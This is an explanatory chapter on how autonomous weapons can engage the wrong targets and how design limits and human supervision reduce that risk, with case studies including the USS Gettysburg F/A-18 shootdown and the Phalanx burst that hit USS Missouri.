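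Expected harm is an average, though, so it doesn't show whether errors are spread out over time or happen all at once. That difference supports Scharre's argument, because 50 autonomous weapons that share a fault may make 600 wrong engagements in one minute. An army may be unable to withstand that even if its long-run average is low. His argument is therefore convincing about the worst case but doesn't establish that autonomous weapons do more harm overall. He also accepts that going without them can be dangerous. At least 30 countries have defensive weapons with supervised autonomous modes, because a salvo of missiles could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot.

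### Escalation between states

A single wrong engagement can do far more harm than the munition itself if it leads another state to retaliate. Scharre gives the example of a fully autonomous drone patrolling during a crisis. It might attack an enemy radar that would be a legitimate target in wartime, even though its commander did not want to start a war. Sending the drone on patrol would in effect leave the decision to start hostilities to the drone.

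If both sides have weapons that return fire automatically, the exchange could grow before anyone intervenes. If each engagement provokes an average of *k* engagements in return, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which levels off at 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. With *k* = 0.5, one mistaken engagement leads to a total of two. With *k* = 2, it leads to 63 after five rounds of replies. Those five rounds take 50 seconds if each takes 10 seconds, but 50 minutes if people take ten minutes to approve each one, which may be enough time for the two governments to talk by telephone.

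Analysts call such a rapid exchange a "flash war", which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions among the feared effects of military AI. The name recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 percent within minutes.

US regulators traced the crash to an automated program that sold stock-index futures called E-Minis for a single firm. According to Scharre, the program completed the sale within 20 minutes, when it would normally have taken several hours, and other firms' high-speed trading programs reacted to it. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to the regulators, quoted in Drum (2010), selling pressure eased during the pause and prices stabilized when trading resumed. The original program kept selling until 2:51, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash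 crash, say regulators* reports, but by then the market was rising. The pause apparently interrupted the reaction without correcting the program that had started it.

The cause is still in dispute. The regulators found no market manipulation, according to a New York Times passage that Drum quotes. But in 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and an enforcement official at one of those regulators said the trader's conduct helped create the conditions for the crash.

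Autonomous weapons resemble automated trading systems in some important ways. Rival armed forces, like rival traders, conceal how their systems will react, so nobody can test the two sides' software together beforehand. Both kinds of system can also act faster than their supervisors can work out what is happening.

War has no equivalent of the circuit breakers that regulators introduced after the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010. These stopped trading in a share for five minutes across all US markets if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Sharp price drops continued, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 circuit breakers tripped. Scharre points out that nobody has the authority to call a time-out in war. Without a pause that binds both sides, as a market pause binds all traders, an armed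 force that stops alone may lose its ships to an enemy that keeps fighting.

Military exchanges also face limits that markets don't. Missiles take time to arrive, launchers run out of ammunition, and most weapons can reach only nearby targets, whereas a price change reaches every trader almost immediately. A flash war would also require governments to let weapons return fire without permission. However, the loss of a ship can't be reversed within minutes, as a fall in share prices can.

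A Soviet false alarm on 26 September 1983 is a closer military parallel. Satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for launches, and the warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. The Soviet leadership could have asked Washington over the hotline, but it had little reason to believe a denial. Scharre treats the case as evidence for keeping a person in the decision. It is only one case, though, and nobody knows what the leadership would have done if Petrov had reported an attack.

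How much time leaders have also depends on their other forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government confident that it can retaliate has less reason to act on an uncertain warning, though that confidence would be less help to a frigate captain under fire from a drone.

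The most direct evidence about escalation comes from a wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). People played the two sides in a conflict involving AI and autonomous systems, whose speed led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, the players also changed how autonomous their systems were, which suggests that leaders might reduce human control when a mistake would be most dangerous. RAND describes the work as exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. The outcome of one game depends on its scenario, rules and players, so it shows how escalation could happen but not how likely it is.

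## Design limits on where, when and what a weapon may attack

A design limit is a part or setting that prevents a weapon from attacking outside conditions chosen beforehand, such as a certain area or time. Users need limits that work without human intervention when a weapon can make a dozen mistakes before anyone stops it. Some limits make a wrong attack less likely and others reduce the harm it does, but any of them can fail.

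| Measure | What it mainly reduces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Arming delay or interlock | Probability | One cause defeats two barriers |
| Limit on area | Probability | The weapon is wrong about its position |
| Limit on time | Probability | The situation changes before time runs out |
| Limit on shots | Consequences | Many weapons each use their allowance |
| Limit on target type | Probability | The recognizer mislabels an object |
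| Firing sector | Probability | A friendly unit moves into it |
| Friendly-force list or IFF check | Probability | The list is out of date, or the equipment is faulty |
| Recall or wave-off | Consequences, and probability if it comes early enough | The order comes too late or never arrives |
| Self-destruction or self-deactivation | Consequences | The mechanism does not work |

### Fuzes and arming delays

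A fuze sets off a warhead at the target and keeps it from exploding before then. According to Redington's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a US Army briefing, fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. During the Second World War, designers began to require two independent "environments" before a fuze could arm, meaning physical conditions that should occur together only in a real launch. For an artillery shell, these can be the shock of firing and the spin from the barrel. A shell that falls off a lorry gets a shock but no spin, so its fuze doesn't arm. The fuze also stays unarmed until the shell is far enough from its own crew, a point called safe separation.

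The Pentagon's fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, sets a maximum failure rate for each phase:

| Phase | Accidental arming | Accidental explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From launch until the munition leaves the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From the tube to safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The first row applies to each fuze over its whole life before launch, including years of storage and transport, not to each year or each time someone handles it.

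Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 times just meet the one-in-a-million limit if their failures are independent. If 1 percent of each barrier's failures also disable the other, the pair fails about 11 times in a million. An earlier revision of the standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, therefore requires a fuze's safety system not to be susceptible to common-mode (common-cause) failures. It also bans any single point of failure before arming starts.

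Showing a rate of one in a million by testing alone would require testing about 3 million fuzes without a failure. The Department of Defense asks for tests and analysis "to the extent practical", and engineers calculate the rate with fault trees. Some of the component failure rates in those trees come from what Redington calls "conservative engineering judgment". The one-in-a-million accident rate is therefore mostly calculated from the design rather than measured. Redington warns that systems still fail in ways nobody thought of, usually because of something a person did.

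The briefing also describes a useful way to deal with software. The analyst assumes that the software always fails, rather than estimating how often, and checks whether the remaining barriers meet the limit. Designers could likewise assume that a learned target recognizer classifies every object as a target, then work out how much harm the limits on area, time and shots would still allow. Few weapons that search for targets would do well on this test, but it would show how much of their safety depends on the recognizer.

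A fuze mainly protects people near the launcher. Beyond safe separation, it works as well against a bus as against a tank.

### Torpedoes that turned back

Designers can also delay or restrict a weapon's seeker. Homing torpedoes made this necessary in the Second World War, because they could home on the ship that launched them or on another friendly vessel. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* describes several remedies:

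- **Straight enabling run.** The torpedo ran straight to the target's vicinity before it began homing, which left the launching ship well behind.
- **Ceiling switch.** This turned off homing above a preset depth, such as 40 feet, so a torpedo dropped from an aircraft to hunt a submarine would not pursue a ship on the surface.
- **Floor switch.** This turned off homing at greater depths, which protected a submerged submarine from the torpedoes it fired at surface escorts.
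- **Anti-circular-run device.** This kept a torpedo from circling back towards its launcher.

According to NavWeaps, torpedoes occasionally turned back on the launching vessel during the war, "with disastrous results". The US Navy required a later torpedo, the Mark 35, to have a feature to prevent this, as well as a search ceiling and floor that the crew could set.

These devices made a torpedo less likely to hit a friendly ship without requiring it to recognize one. A ceiling switch only has to measure depth, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a recognizer. But it protects everything above the ceiling, including an enemy submarine on the surface, and does not protect a friendly submarine below it.

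### Limits on area

An area limit confines a weapon's attacks to a geographic area stored in its software. This reduces the number of non-targets the weapon encounters, especially if the commander chooses an area with little traffic. The limit fails if the weapon leaves the area without detecting that it has left, or if someone the commander wants to protect enters the area.

American forces had both problems in the 1991 Gulf War, though people rather than software made the decisions. The Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* describes two A-10 aircraft assigned to a "kill box", an area where pilots could fire on any appropriate target. The box lay just inside Kuwait, but on 24 January the pilots attacked a convoy of US Marines two kilometres inside Saudi Arabia. The day was clear, and a sand bank marked the line that was supposed to protect friendly forces. The aircraft made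 four passes and caused two minor injuries.

A month later, two American Bradley fighting vehicles became separated from their battalion and ended up about a kilometre inside a neighbouring brigade's sector. Tanks from that brigade, still within their own sector, received permission to fire and destroyed both vehicles, killing a driver.

An automatic boundary is only as reliable as the weapon's navigation. Designers can allow for ordinary errors by adding a margin. Suppose a drone may attack inside a square ten kilometres wide, but its calculated position could be wrong by up to one kilometre in any direction. It must not attack in the outermost kilometre, which leaves 64 of the 100 square kilometres. If the possible error grows to two kilometres, 36 remain. At five kilometres none remain, and the drone has to end its mission.

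A shrinking boundary like this would work well when jamming gradually degrades navigation, provided the drone estimates its own error correctly. Spoofing can defeat it, because a false signal may appear precise while placing the drone 20 kilometres from its real position. To guard against this, the drone needs a second source of position, such as motion sensors or images of the terrain, and a rule to stop if the two positions do not match.

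### Limits on time

A time limit ends the search after a set number of minutes. If a munition covers new ground at a steady rate, halving its search time halves the area it searches. The search-munition formula shows how this affects both kinds of error.

Take the earlier example of a munition that searches 50 square kilometres, recognizes 90 percent of the targets it meets and has a false-target attack rate of 0.01 per square kilometre. Halving the area to 25 square kilometres changes the results in three steps:

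1. If there is no target, the chance of a false attack falls from 39 percent to 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22 percent.
2. If there is a target in the half that the munition searches, the munition attacks it with probability 0.9 × (1 − e^(−0.25)) / 0.25, or 80 percent.
3. If the target is equally likely to be in either half, the munition attacks it only 40 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a full search.

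The result depends heavily on how much the commander knows about the target's location:

| Search | Misses a target that is present | Attacks a non-target, target present | Attacks a non-target, no target present |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 sq km, target equally likely anywhere | 29% | 23% | 39% |
| Half the area, 50% chance the target is there | 60% | 17% | 22% |
| Half the area, 90% chance the target is there | 28% | 14% | 22% |
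| All 50 sq km, beginning with the half where the target is 90% likely to be | 22% | 16% | 39% |

Without information about the target's location, halving the search roughly doubles the share of missed targets but reduces false attacks by only a quarter when a target is present, which is a poor trade for many missions. With good information, the limit raises missed targets from 22 to 28 percent but cuts false attacks from 39 to 22 percent when the target has left the area. A tight limit therefore makes sense when the commander knows where the target was but not whether it is still there.

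A limit on the age of the information, by contrast, reduces both false attacks and missed targets. The warship in the earlier missile example could be anywhere in nearly 80 square nautical miles after ten minutes, but in only about 20 after five. Halving the delay before a missile arrives therefore cuts the area it must search by three-quarters, while still covering everywhere the warship could be. However, the limit prevents the missile from attacking distant ships unless someone updates their position during its flight.

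### Limits on shots and target types

A limit on the number of shots restricts how many wrong attacks can follow the first, but it does not prevent the first. Suppose a drone with many missiles searches the same 50 square kilometres when no target is present, and makes an average of 0.5 false attacks per mission. If its software allows at most one attack per mission, the average falls only to 0.39.

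The benefit of a limit on shots is much larger when the drone makes errors that testers did not predict. If an unfamiliar type of lorry raises the false-target attack rate twentyfold, the drone makes an average of ten false attacks without the limit and no more than one with it. The limit is weaker for a fleet, because 50 drones with one attack each can still make 50 wrong attacks. A shared limit across the fleet would solve this, but the drones would need to communicate.

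Limiting the types of target a munition may attack reduces the number of other objects it can mistake for a target. In the earlier example, the munition's false-target attack rate was 0.008 per square kilometre for lorries and 0.002 for buses. Suppose it attacked the civilian lorries because it mistook them for military supply lorries. If the commander takes supply lorries off the target list, the total rate falls to 0.002, and the chance of a false attack in an area without targets drops from 39 to about 10 percent. However, the munition also no longer attacks real supply lorries.

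The weapon still relies on its recognizer to identify which objects belong to the remaining types. If the recognizer labels a bus as a missile launcher, a target list that contains only missile launchers will not prevent an attack on the bus.

### The Phalanx that fired at chaff

A firing sector is the range of directions in which a gun may fire. Mechanical stops or software can enforce it, but either can be missing or inactive, as the Lohatla accident showed.

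On 25 February 1991, the American frigate USS Jarrett was operating off Kuwait, two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri, with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. Missouri released chaff to confuse radar-guided missiles, and Jarrett's gun fired a short burst at the chaff. According to the Department of Defense, Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. One went through the outer metal and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

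Published accounts differ on the circumstances. The Department of Defense places the burst during an Iraqi missile attack, in which a British destroyer shot down the missile. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, after the crew of another British destroyer saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned of a probable missile. If the second account is right, Missouri's crew released chaff because of a false alarm, and a friendly gun fired at the chaff.

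The Department of Defense calls the event a malfunction but gives no technical cause. If the chaff met the gun's criteria for a target, the gun worked as specified and the fault was in the specification. Repairing Jarrett's gun would then have left every other Phalanx with the same fault.

A firing sector that excluded Missouri might have prevented the hits with little loss of coverage. The battleship was about 270 metres long, so at that distance it took up no more than about five degrees of the horizon. Blocking ten degrees around it would have removed less than 3 percent of the gun's coverage. But the direction from one ship to the other changes as they manoeuvre, so a fixed blocked sector would soon have pointed away from the battleship. Software could move the sector with the battleship if it received the ship's current position. The gun still could not have fired at a missile approaching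 from the blocked direction.

The distance between the ships probably limited the damage too. Most of the rounds had lost so much energy that they bounced off.

### Friendly-force lists and IFF checks

Before a launch, a combat system can compare the target's position with the reported positions of friendly forces and send an IFF challenge. A match or a valid reply can block the launch or warn the crew. These checks make friendly fire less likely but do little to protect civilians, whose positions are usually not reported.

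Both checks failed aboard the American cruiser USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024. The ship fired missiles at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed the first jet after its two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second. Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile from the Houthis, a Yemeni group that had been attacking ships. The ship's commanding officer decided to fire, so the weapon did not choose its own target.

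Gettysburg's IFF had several intermittent faults, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had also become unreliable, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers aboard the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown".

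A faulty check is especially dangerous when people believe it works. Suppose a ship tracks nine friendly aircraft and one missile, and a working IFF gets a reply from 95 percent of friendly aircraft. On average, the missile and 0.45 friendly aircraft will be silent, so a silent track has a 69 percent chance of being the missile. If the IFF is broken, all ten tracks are silent, and the chance is only 10 percent. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will greatly overestimate the chance that a silent track is the missile.

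The ship's system could reduce this danger by testing the IFF continually and displaying the result next to each unanswered challenge. The crew could then follow a stricter rule while the IFF is down, such as requiring another source of identification. That rule would add risk in the Red Sea, where a real missile might leave the crew no time to find another source.

A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem on Gettysburg affected surface ships "across the board", which makes it a potential common-cause failure. The Navy said it had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' combat system. But better software would not have fixed the lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup" (sailors challenging a mistake firmly enough) aboard the cruiser, which the Navy emphasizes in its own summary.

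### Recall and wave-off

A recall brings a weapon back before it attacks, and a wave-off cancels an attack already in progress. Either works only if someone notices the mistake, the order reaches the weapon, and the weapon still has time to turn away.

Gettysburg's crew fired the two missiles within about a minute. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but according to the investigation quoted by Air Force Times, the officer on watch gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The second jet escaped because its pilot accelerated and the missile's motor burned out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

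Designers of a remotely supervised weapon must decide what it does when the link fails. It can attack unless it receives an order to stop, or attack only if it receives permission. Suppose an army plans 100 attacks, five of them on the wrong objects. The link is down 20 percent of the time, and when it works, the supervisor catches half of the wrong attacks.

| Design | Right attacks | Wrong attacks |
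|---|---|---|
| Attacks unless told to stop | 95 | 3 |
| Attacks only with permission | 76 | 2 |

Requiring permission prevents one more wrong attack but also 19 right ones. If an enemy jams every link, the design that requires permission makes no attacks, while the other makes all 100, including the five wrong ones. An enemy therefore has a strong reason to jam weapons that need permission, and an army under that pressure may be tempted to switch to the other design.

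A wave-off after launch may not change the number of unintended engagements, because the 2023 definition also counts misses, but it can still save everyone aboard an airliner. If an operator recalls a loitering munition before it selects the airliner, no engagement occurs.

### Self-destruction and self-deactivation

A mine or a missed torpedo can remain dangerous after its users have lost control of it. Governments addressed this problem in 1907 with Hague Convention VIII. In the text that the US State Department publishes, the convention forbids:

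- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them;
- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose; and
- torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target.

The one-hour rule limits area as well as time. A mine drifting at two knots can travel two nautical miles in an hour, but 336 in a week. The rule on anchored mines treats a broken mooring as a sign that the mine is no longer where its users put it. The third rule is harder to apply to homing torpedoes, because one that passes its target may turn and search again, so it is debatable when it has missed.

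*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on the treaty, notes that the treaty has never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907. The treaty covers only automatic contact mines, not modern mines that react to a ship's magnetic field or noise. The article nevertheless concludes that the treaty influenced customary law on sea mines.

Later rules for land mines contain percentages. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, distinguishes a self-destruction mechanism, which destroys the mine, from self-deactivation, in which an essential component such as a battery runs out for good. Anti-personnel mines delivered by artillery, missiles or aircraft need both:

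1. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
2. With self-deactivation as a backup, no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to ten may still work after 120. If exactly 10 percent fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in only 1 percent of those mines. A battery is a good backup because it runs out on its own. If it runs out early, it could disable the self-destruction mechanism, but the mine will no longer work either.

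The same standards apply to anti-personnel mines laid by hand, unless soldiers place them in a marked, fenced and monitored area and clear them before leaving. Another exception covers mines that throw fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees. Soldiers may use these without a fence for up to 72 hours if the mines are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians away. For other mines delivered from a distance, such as anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires these mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no percentages.

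The percentages are requirements for how manufacturers design and build the mines, not results measured after a war. The M85 bomblet, which also had a self-destruction mechanism, failed about ten times as often at several sites in Lebanon as in tests. Even if the mechanism works perfectly, a mine can injure people until it self-destructs, and the explosion may hurt someone nearby. A deactivated mine is safer, but it looks the same as a live one, so people still can't use the land until someone clears it.

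### When a weapon cannot stay within its limits

Under the 1907 rules, a mine should become harmless once it is out of its users' control. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines, but it sets a similar default for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They must complete engagements within a time frame, area and other limits consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must terminate the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

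A drone's software could implement this by checking several conditions just before an attack:

1. Is the drone's position inside the approved area, allowing for navigation error?
2. Is there time left?
3. Is there an attack left in its allowance?
4. Is the object on the target list and absent from the list of friendly forces?
5. Has anyone ordered it to stop?

To follow the default strictly, the software must treat a missing answer as a reason not to attack. If the drone can't calculate its position, for instance, the software should not treat it as still inside the area. If the link is working, the drone can query the operator, and otherwise it can break off the attack.

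The default does not help when a check gives an undetected wrong answer, either because of spoofing or because a recognizer misidentifies an object with high confidence. The directive lists jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, so a weapon's designers are still responsible for reducing the risk when an enemy uses deception.

A weapon that breaks off an attack also needs a safe place to go. A drone may be able to circle or return, but a missile has to come down. If it breaks off over a town, the debris or the warhead may kill people who were never near the original target. Planners can reduce this danger by choosing beforehand an empty area that the missile can reach from every point on its route.

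Every additional check can also block a valid attack. If each of the five checks wrongly stops 2 percent of valid attacks, independently of the others, together they block about 10 percent. Ten such checks would block about 18 percent. Crews who often see a safeguard stop valid attacks have a reason to switch it off, which also removes its protection against unintended ones.

An army can usually accept these losses when a drone is searching for lorries, since it can send another drone the next day. For a ship under missile attack, holding fire may lead to more deaths than a wrong shot would. A Phalanx gun that stopped whenever a data link failed would protect friendly aircraft, but it would stop when its own crew most needed it to fire. For such weapons, limits that leave most of their coverage intact, such as a narrow blocked sector around a friendly ship, are more practical than a general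 rule to stop when in doubt.

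## Human supervision as a safeguard

To stop a wrong engagement before the munition arrives, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, have the authority to intervene, and have a control that works in time.

A supervisor must succeed at all four stages to stop a wrong engagement, so the probabilities of success multiply. If the chance of success at each stage is 90 percent, given success at the earlier ones, the supervisor stops 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of wrong engagements. If a confusing display cuts the chance of understanding the problem to 20 percent, the supervisor stops only about 15 percent. A perfect stop button would then raise that to only about 16 percent.

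### How much time there is

An object flying at 300 metres per second, about the speed of many anti-ship missiles, covers 20 kilometres in 67 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes 22 seconds. A crew that first sees the object at 20 kilometres has even less time to decide whether to fire, because the interceptor must launch early enough to meet the object at a safe distance.

Suppose the ship has to hit the object at least 2 kilometres away and its interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second. The latest moment to fire follows in three steps:

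1. The interceptor needs 2 seconds to fly 2 kilometres.
2. In those 2 seconds the slower object flies 0.6 kilometres and the faster one 1.8, so the interceptor must leave when they are 2.6 and 3.8 kilometres away.
3. The slower object reaches that point (20 − 2.6) / 0.3 = 58 seconds after the first sighting, and the faster one after (20 − 3.8) / 0.9 = 18 seconds.

The equipment also takes time. The last row of the table allows 8 seconds for the system to form and label a track and 4 seconds for the launch.

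| | 300 m/s | 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Object reaches the ship | 67 s | 22 s |
| Latest launch | 58 s | 18 s |
| Left for a person to decide | 46 s | 6 s |

In 46 seconds an officer can repeat an IFF challenge and ask the carrier whether it has aircraft in that direction. Six seconds is enough to press a button but hardly enough to determine whether to press it. Reserving time for another interceptor, in case the first misses, would shorten both times.

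The ship would have to detect the faster object at 56 kilometres to give the crew 46 seconds against it. A sea-skimming missile stays below the ship's horizon until it is much closer than that, so the ship would need a radar aircraft overhead and a working link to it.

### Approving shots and vetoing them

A supervisor can control a weapon by approving each shot or by vetoing shots that will otherwise go ahead. The difference matters most when the supervisor runs out of time, because the weapon then fires only under the second arrangement.

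Suppose a system proposes 100 engagements, 95 against missiles and five against friendly aircraft. Suppose also that a supervisor who decides in time recognizes four out of five friendly aircraft and never mistakes a missile for one.

| Chance of deciding in time | Supervisor's role | Missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Approves | 90 | 1.0 |
| 95% | Vetoes | 95 | 1.2 |
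| 20% | Approves | 19 | 0.2 |
| 20% | Vetoes | 95 | 4.2 |

Requiring a supervisor's approval and giving the supervisor a veto give similar results when there is enough time to decide. When the supervisor is too slow, requiring approval lets four out of five missiles through, and a veto saves hardly any of the friendly aircraft, much as if the data link were broken.

How long the supervisor has to veto a shot also depends on when the automatic weapon fires. If the ship in the example fires as early as possible at the slower object, the interceptor arrives about 17 seconds after the label appears on the screen, but if the ship waits until the last safe moment, the supervisor has 46 seconds before the launch command. Waiting gives up the chance of another shot, so it suits a ship facing one doubtful track better than a ship facing a salvo. A veto after launch works only if the missile can receive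 the order and destroy itself or turn away.

The table assumes that people judge equally well in both roles, which may be too simple. A supervisor who must approve each target at least has to look at it, whereas one with a veto has to spot the problem without being asked. But someone who has approved several hundred correct targets in a row may look less carefully at the next one.

### Automation bias and vigilance

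Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, as the Patriot crew did in 2003 when it fired at a Tornado that the system had labelled a missile. It can also lead them to do nothing because the machine gave no warning.

People are mostly right to trust a reliable machine, which makes the bias hard to remove. Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong, and a crew handles 200 labelled tracks a year in training. The crew would see a wrong label about once every five years, and a soldier who changes jobs after two years would probably never see one. Accepting every label would be right 999 times in 1,000, so the supervisor gets little practice at catching a wrong one.

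Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for a rare event, suffers for the same reason. Skill suffers too, because an operator who only watches the system identify aircraft gets little practice identifying them. Hawley's account of training and turnover in the Patriot force fits this pattern. He argues that supervising an automated weapon takes more expertise than operating a manual one, so having a person at the console is not enough to provide a safeguard.

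Training can even teach the wrong habit. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), written by an Indian Air Force officer, quotes a Patriot platoon leader who considered the air battles in training unrealistic, with so much happening at once that "all it trains you to do is just react". Crews trained this way may get faster at approving the machine's choices without getting better at judging them.

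The size of the effect in combat is difficult to measure. Someone in a simulator or laboratory knows that it is a test, faces no danger, and usually meets far more machine errors than a real crew would. The first two differences could make people more relaxed about an error or more willing to wait, while frequent errors probably make them more suspicious of the machine. Such tests are better for comparing two displays or training methods than for predicting what share of wrong shots a tired crew would stop. Accidents provide evidence from real conditions, but investigators seldom examine wrong shots that somebody prevented.

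### USS Gettysburg

The shootdown of a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024 is unusually well documented because the Navy published a redacted 152-page investigation a year later. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was the air defence commander for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts, but officers aboard Truman controlled the fighters. The people who controlled the missiles were therefore on a different ship from those who knew where the friendly aircraft were.

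The two ships had little practice working together. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the group, according to TWZ. An official told investigators that he would have liked a group exercise longer than two days, so that crews could try something else when a procedure didn't work. Gettysburg's Mode 5 IFF, the current encrypted type, was also unreliable, averaging eleven faults a day in the week before the accident, according to Shukla.

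On 21 December the group launched its first strike on the Houthis in Yemen. Members of Truman's air wing could not recall anyone from Gettysburg's air defence team attending the rehearsal. The cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand over targets to each other.

The evening went roughly as follows, in Coordinated Universal Time:

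- **About 6:15 p.m.** Gettysburg lost the Link 16 data link. It returned shortly after 9 p.m., but investigators still listed a problem with its position reports among the ship's deficiencies.
- **During the evening.** The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew had expected. Commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's commanding officer so much that he called his superiors to voice concern.
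- **In the last five hours.** The IFF failed and the crew reset it five times. Nobody reported this to the strike group, although its standing orders required working IFF on every ship.
- **Shortly before the shooting.** The cruiser limited its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble too.
- **11:23 p.m.** Gettysburg detected two tracks. They were F/A-18s on their way to land, one of them a tanker that had just refuelled the other.
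- **11:24 or 11:25 p.m.** The ship announced that it was engaging and fired a missile at the leading jet, in what its crew took to be self-defence. About 40 seconds later it fired at the other.

A new watch had also taken over in the cruiser's combat information centre while the jets were returning, which helps explain why the operators did not know about the IFF fault. According to The Washington Times (2025), "multiple data points" should have shown them that the jets were friendly. Shukla's account suggests that these may have included the leading jet's descent through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, about half the speed of the slower object in the time budget, and its check-in with the carrier's approach controllers.

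The jets' crews could do little to correct the mistake. They had switched off their electronic warfare equipment for landing. The leading crew at first thought the missile was meant for a Houthi drone, and ejected when it turned towards them. The launches also endangered the helicopter. Its crew had no warning of them, and the glare of the first launch overwhelmed their night vision goggles.

The accident is a good test of supervision by veto because the strike group used "command by negation", which lets a subordinate such as Gettysburg's captain act as he thinks the commander would want unless the commander forbids it. The cruiser announced the engagement by radio, which gave others a chance to object. But the missiles were in the air almost at once, and both engagements were over within about two minutes.

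All four requirements for a supervisor were weak or missing:

| Requirement | What happened |
|---|---|
| Notice | The strike group's lawyer saw that the supposed missile had a friendly track |
| Understand | Word of possible friendly fire spread over the next few minutes |
| Authority | The officer on watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes |
| Control that works in time | People aboard the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire |

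Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose sensors and links all work, and that the known faults called for tighter control. This is persuasive for the minutes before the tracks appeared, when commanders could have ordered the cruiser to check every unknown contact with Truman. Requiring approval of each shot would have been less useful, because the officers giving it needed five minutes to react and a real missile might have arrived first.

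Investigators mainly blamed Gettysburg's commanding officer, whom the Navy relieved in January 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, they called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted part of the responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question more.

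Gettysburg's system labelled the jets "unknown", and people decided that they were missiles, so they were not simply obeying a machine. People were treating the lack of a friendly signal as a sign of an enemy long before the ship's software existed. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) describes how the burden of proof had long been on the aircraft, so one that failed to prove itself friendly would almost certainly be considered hostile.

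### Kuwait and the Gulf in 2026

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, according to a US Central Command statement quoted in JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says*. All six crew members ejected safely, and the cause was under investigation.

The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the three jets, although "air defences" suggests a missile battery on the ground. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* summarizes that report and notes that Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, another summary, adds that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15s hostile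 when they appeared on radar.

No official findings on the cause appear to have become public by early December. The Congressional Research Service lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), but that classification does not explain why they were hit. It is still unclear, for example, whether the F-15s' IFF was on. A former US Air Force pilot quoted by NDTV said that the attack would not have been justified even if the IFF had been off, because merely flying does not show hostile intent.

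If the newspaper's account is right, one pilot made the same mistake three times, presumably because all three shots followed from a single wrong identification. This would show that a person who decides on each shot does not always notice an error before repeating it. Separate decisions only help if the person can learn something between shots that might change their mind.

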